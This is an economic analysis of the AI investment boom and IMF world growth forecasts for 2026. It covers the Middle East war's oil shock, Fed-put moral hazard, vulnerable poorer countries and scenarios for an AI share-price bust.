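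Investors have some reason to expect help. In *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2021), Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that falling share prices had been a good predictor of Fed rate cuts since the mid-1990s, mainly because policymakers expected shareholders who had lost money to spend less. The IMF discussed the risks of central bank help only briefly, in connection with hedge funds and government bonds. It warned that repeated emergency lending could create moral hazard and make central banks reluctant to raise rates for fear of upsetting markets.

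The dot-com crash is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. The S&P 500 lost about half its value despite the Fed's rate cuts, so anyone who bought shares in the hope of a rescue did badly. Refusing to cut would also hurt workers who never owned AI shares.

A better objection is that rate cuts can feed the next bubble. In *Housing and Monetary Policy* (2007), John Taylor of Stanford University argued that the Fed kept rates too low for too long after the crash and that higher rates would have prevented much of the housing boom. Ben Bernanke replied in 2010 that careless mortgage lending mattered more and that supervision was the better remedy. Both could be partly right, and either way the Fed would have to watch lending closely while rates were low.

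Moral hazard is a more serious problem when a government rescues particular companies. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout because other developers could replace one that failed. That promise is believable if a single developer fails, but it would be harder to keep if several failed together and threatened their lenders.

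### Countries with little room to respond

Many poorer countries could not cut rates in a crisis even if their economies were shrinking. When frightened investors are withdrawing their money, a rate cut gives them another reason to leave, and the currency falls further. Imported food and fuel then cost more, and dollar debts become harder to repay. If a government owes 30 percent of GDP in dollars and its currency loses a fifth of its value, the debt grows to 37.5 percent of GDP. Some central banks would have to raise rates during a slump.

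A fall in the dollar would spare them part of this, but they would still pay more to borrow if investors avoided risky bonds. Energy importers with few links to the AI industry, including many low-income countries, are in the worst position. By October 2026 they already faced expensive imports, weaker currencies and falling real incomes. They had gained little from the AI boom, but its end could still hurt them. Cuts in foreign aid have also reduced what their governments can spend.

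Under the IMF's advice, countries may in some cases buy or sell foreign currency or temporarily restrict flows of money across their borders. Selling foreign currency requires dollar reserves, which the poorest countries often lack, so some would need IMF loans. The poorest countries would also benefit if the Fed cut its rate, because investors would earn less on safe American assets and have more reason to lend abroad. High American inflation could delay that cut and the relief it would bring.

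## What happened to the world economy in 2026

The world economy grew more slowly in 2026 than the IMF had forecast in January, mainly because a war in the Middle East made energy scarce and expensive. Technology companies spent even more on AI data centres than they had planned in January, which offset part of the war's effect on growth.

### The forecasts from January to October

The war began at the end of February. In April the IMF (2026) forecast global growth of 3.1 percent for the year, down from its January forecast of 3.3 percent. It said that without the war it would have raised the forecast to 3.4 percent. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) lowered the forecast to 3.0 percent, and the October WEO raised it back to 3.1 percent.

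| World growth, percent | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| April, without the war | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| April, with the war | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| July | – | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| October | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In April the economists assumed the fighting would last a few more weeks and the region's energy exports would return to normal by midyear. But the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil, was still closed in October, when the IMF assumed it would reopen in March 2027, as Xinhua reported.

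In April, the IMF had expected oil to average $82 a barrel in 2026. By October it expected almost $96, close to the $100 in its "adverse" scenario from April, which described a longer war. Yet the growth forecast was no lower than in April.

According to Xinhua, the IMF estimated that closing the strait would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points in 2026 if nobody had adapted. Gulf producers sent oil by other routes, other countries pumped more, and buyers used up their stocks. The world also needs less oil for each dollar of output than it once did. Together these changes reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

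A 0.3-point loss from the war is enough to explain the whole gap between the 3.4 percent growth that the IMF would have forecast without the war and the 3.1 percent it forecast in October. The match is partly luck, because the figures are rounded and other things changed during the year. For example, AI investment grew faster than expected, while central banks raised interest rates.

An AI bust would have hurt different countries from those that suffered most in 2026. In the IMF's April simulation of one, the United States lost 1.5 percent of its output, more than the euro area or China. The IMF's actual forecast for American growth in 2026 fell only from 2.4 percent in January to 2.3 percent in October, and its forecast for China stayed at 4.5 percent. The worst losses were in the Gulf, where by October the IMF expected Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 percent and those of Bahrain,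 Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar by more than 10 percent.

### How AI spending softened the blow

The small improvement between July and October came largely from AI. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the IMF raised its forecasts for rich countries building AI infrastructure, and especially for countries supplying the hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

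South Korea, whose chip boom Gopinath had pointed to in May, is the clearest case. Its exports in September were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网, and Japan's were up by a fifth.

The IMF's explanations of this growth differed slightly during the year. In July it credited both investment and productivity gains from AI, according to IANS's *Global economy resilient despite war* (2026). In October Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, described the boom as a boost to demand and said the main productivity gain was still to come. She thought that gain could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade.

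Building a data centre adds to growth even if it never earns its money back. Strong AI spending in 2026 therefore helped the world economy through the war, but it did not rule out the disappointing returns that the IMF had warned about in January.

In January the IMF assumed that the technology boom would slow somewhat. Instead, spending by the four largest cloud and internet companies accelerated. In October the IMF again assumed that AI demand would moderate, according to the Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The IMF's forecast of 3.4 percent growth in 2027 therefore already accounts for that slowdown, and a bust would reduce growth further.

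Some cooling is likely even if AI succeeds, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose the four companies increase their spending from $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027 and then keep it there. They would add $270 billion to demand in 2027 but nothing more in 2028, even though they would still be spending a record amount. Chipmakers that had expanded their factories expecting further increases would have too much capacity.

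The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That would average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year.

### Fewer countries behind the growth

In January the IMF said that world growth depended on too few sources. By October the IMF calculated that 32 economies accounted for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April. It had also lowered its forecasts for almost half of all economies.

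AI partly explains why some countries did better than others. The Associated Press reported that the United States and China accounted for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, so countries that sold to them did well. Poorer countries that imported energy and had no part in the chip trade did badly. Growth in emerging and developing economies as a whole was on course to drop from 4.5 percent in 2025 to 3.7 percent.

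But the count of 32 probably exaggerates the role of AI, because the war affects the count too. Suppose growing economies add $110 of output and shrinking ones lose $10, for a net gain of $100. If the IMF measures each country's contribution against that net gain, the largest growers reach 95 percent by supplying $95 of the $110. If no economy shrank and the world still gained $100, they would have to supply $95 of the $100, which would take more countries. Deep recessions in the Gulf could therefore lower the count even if growth elsewhere were as widely spread as before.

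### The revised figure for 2025

In the October figures, world growth fell from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026, a drop of 0.4 percentage points. The loss in Gourinchas's warning was also 0.4 points, but it was measured against the forecast, not against the previous year's growth.

The IMF had also raised its estimate of 2025 growth, from 3.3 percent in January to 3.4 in April and 3.5 in October. If the increase came only from output that statisticians had previously missed, the world economy in 2026 was almost exactly as large as the IMF had expected in January. Growth of 3.5 percent in 2025 and 3.1 percent in 2026 makes an economy 6.7 percent larger, the same as two years of 3.3 percent growth. Because the four growth rates are rounded, the actual difference could be up to 0.2 percent either way.

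The comparison looks worse if the revision came from a change in country weights. The IMF gives each country a weight in the world total, so changing the weights alters calculated world growth even if no country grows any faster. Moving one percentage point of weight from a country that grows by 1 percent a year to one that grows by 7 percent adds 0.06 percentage points to world growth. Such a shift of more than three percentage points would explain the whole revision.

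However, new weights would have raised the 2026 figure by a similar amount. On the January weights, the October forecast of 3.1 percent would be only about 2.9 percent, and the shortfall since January would be 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.2.

Comparing growth in 2026 with growth in 2025 is safer, because the October figures for both years use the same weights. In January the IMF expected growth to stay the same in 2026, but by October it expected growth to slow by 0.4 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 0.3 points it attributed to the closure of the strait, though rounding could explain the difference.

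At market exchange rates, the IMF's forecast for world growth in 2026 fell from 2.8 percent in January to 2.6 percent in April. This first downgrade was 0.2 percentage points, the same as in the headline figure.

### The falls in share prices

Share prices fell after the war began, but investors were more worried about inflation than about AI. Bond yields rose, and companies and governments found it moderately harder to raise money, although it was still easy by historical standards. The dollar strengthened somewhat, as it often does when investors are nervous. Gopinath had doubted that it would do so in an AI crash. Its rise in the spring of 2026 does not show whether she was right, because the United States exports oil and gas, and a war in the Gulf hurts it less than most rich countries.

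Tighter credit was one of the two parts of the scenario behind Gourinchas's figure. The IMF's adverse scenario for the war assumed the same rise in corporate spreads. If AI shares had crashed during such an energy crisis, economists would have struggled to separate the damage caused by the crash from the damage caused by the energy crisis.

A fall in share prices in October had more to do with AI. On 13 October, the day the IMF published its new forecast, investors sold AI shares across Asia. South Korea's main share index, the Kospi, dropped by as much as 7 percent and closed 5.5 percent lower. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) attributed that week's fall in chip shares to rising borrowing costs and doubts about whether AI developers could make a profit. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, also lost value, and two Australian data-centre companies postponed plans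 to sell shares to the public.

Gourinchas had raised much the same worries in January. One bad day in Seoul is a poor measure of the danger to American households, however. Yicai's *IMF答一财* (2026) reported the IMF's finding that advanced Asian stock markets had a high *beta* to AI shares, which means they tend to move sharply when AI shares do. If a market's beta is 1.5, a 4 percent fall in AI shares typically goes with a 6 percent fall in that market. Betas were lower in Britain and the euro area, though investors there could still lose money on the American AI shares they owned.

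The IMF never said how large a "moderate" correction would be, but its April simulation, in which shares outside the United States fell by 15 percent, offers a rough standard. The Kospi's loss that day was just over a third as large.

How long a fall in share prices lasts matters at least as much as its size. If shares lost 20 percent for one month and then recovered completely, their average value over the year would be less than 2 percent lower, and few households would change their plans to buy a new car because of that.

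On 13 October, Athanasios Vamvakidis of the IMF told reporters that investors' appetite for risk was very strong, according to Yicai. He said shares outside AI had had a mixed year. He spoke of an AI correction as something that might still happen, and gave little sign that a long slump had begun.

Companies kept investing after October too. Alphabet's shares fell sharply after its results later that month, but it did not abandon its building plans. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, which would have been difficult if investors had given up on AI. But Georgieva said on 6 November that market swings were making central banks' work harder, and that the banks should allow for a possible AI-led slowdown, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown*.

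By then so little of the year was left that a crash would have done almost all its damage to growth in 2027.

### The IMF's warnings after January

In January the IMF had worried about both productivity and profits from AI. The executive summary of its April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) said that disappointing profits could reduce investment and set off an abrupt fall in share prices even if the productivity gains occurred.

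In July, the IMF considered the risks to growth more balanced than in April, but it still listed renewed fighting and a fall in financial markets among them.

Silvana Tenreyro, who became the IMF's director of research after Gourinchas left, presented the October forecast in Bangkok. She called the outlook "highly uneven".

The IMF maintained its warning under its new chief economist. Georgieva wrote in October that disappointing revenue or profits at AI developers could lower share prices, and that losses could then spread through companies that had borrowed heavily and invested in one another. She also wrote that a cyberattack, or an alarming incident involving one of the most advanced AI models, could damage confidence even if the industry's sales were healthy. The January warning had not mentioned this risk.

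At the Bangkok meetings she went further than Gourinchas. 凤凰网 reported that she thought some turbulence was hard to avoid even if the gains from AI came, because people expect too much of a new technology at first and too little later. If AI did not raise productivity at once, disappointed investors might pull out before it had time to.

In the IMF's new bust scenario, American investment drops, Asian exporters lose orders, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. The published accounts disagree about how much this would cost:

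| Account of the October scenario | World growth or output | Investment | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网, drawing on the Wall Street Journal | Growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 | – | – |
| Yicai | GDP up to 0.4 points lower by 2028 | Up to 1.3 points lower | Up to 0.6 points lower |

Yicai's GDP figure matches the one Gourinchas gave in January, but it does not fit well with the figures for investment and consumption. Investment makes up about a quarter of world output and household consumption a little over half. If investment fell by 1.3 percent and consumption by 0.6 percent at the same time, output would fall by 0.6 to 0.7 percent, not 0.4. The figures could still be right if the largest losses came in different years, or if they described only part of the scenario.

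The larger estimate is more plausible, because in April the IMF estimated a loss of 1.2 percent from a similar set of shocks. It may be a loss of output rather than of growth in a single year. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) charts the effect of its scenarios on the level of GDP, and newspapers often describe such a loss as lower growth. Two weak years, rather than one very bad one, could leave output 1.3 percent below the forecast in 2028.

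### What a year without a bust can show

The fall Gourinchas described did not come in time to affect 2026 much, so the year provides almost no evidence about whether the 0.4 percent estimate was right. It also does not show that his warning was wrong, because the warning was conditional on the fall happening.

A year without an AI bust provides only a little evidence about how likely a bust is. Suppose one forecaster thinks the chance of a bust in any year is 10 percent, another thinks it is 40 percent, and you initially consider them equally likely to be right. The first gave a year without a bust a 90 percent chance, and the second gave it a 60 percent chance. After such a year, the chance that the first is right rises from 50 to 60 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.5). You would need several more years without a bust to be confident that the first is right.

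Events in 2026 were a more direct test of another part of the warning, in which Gourinchas and his colleagues said that AI spending was supporting a large part of the world economy. Countries with close links to the AI industry did come through the energy crisis better than others. Some might have done so anyway, since they tend to be richer and can spend more on protecting households from high fuel prices. But South Korea's exports would not have grown by 80 percent without the demand for chips.

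This support also made the world economy more vulnerable to disappointing AI returns. By the end of 2026, companies were spending more on AI than in January, chip exporters had become more dependent on their orders, and developers had borrowed more. Simply subtracting the estimated effect of the moderate correction from the October forecast suggests that growth would have been about 2.7 percent if the correction had come during the war. It would probably have been even lower, because the IMF's estimate assumed that central banks would cut interest rates, and in 2026 they were raising them to fight inflation.
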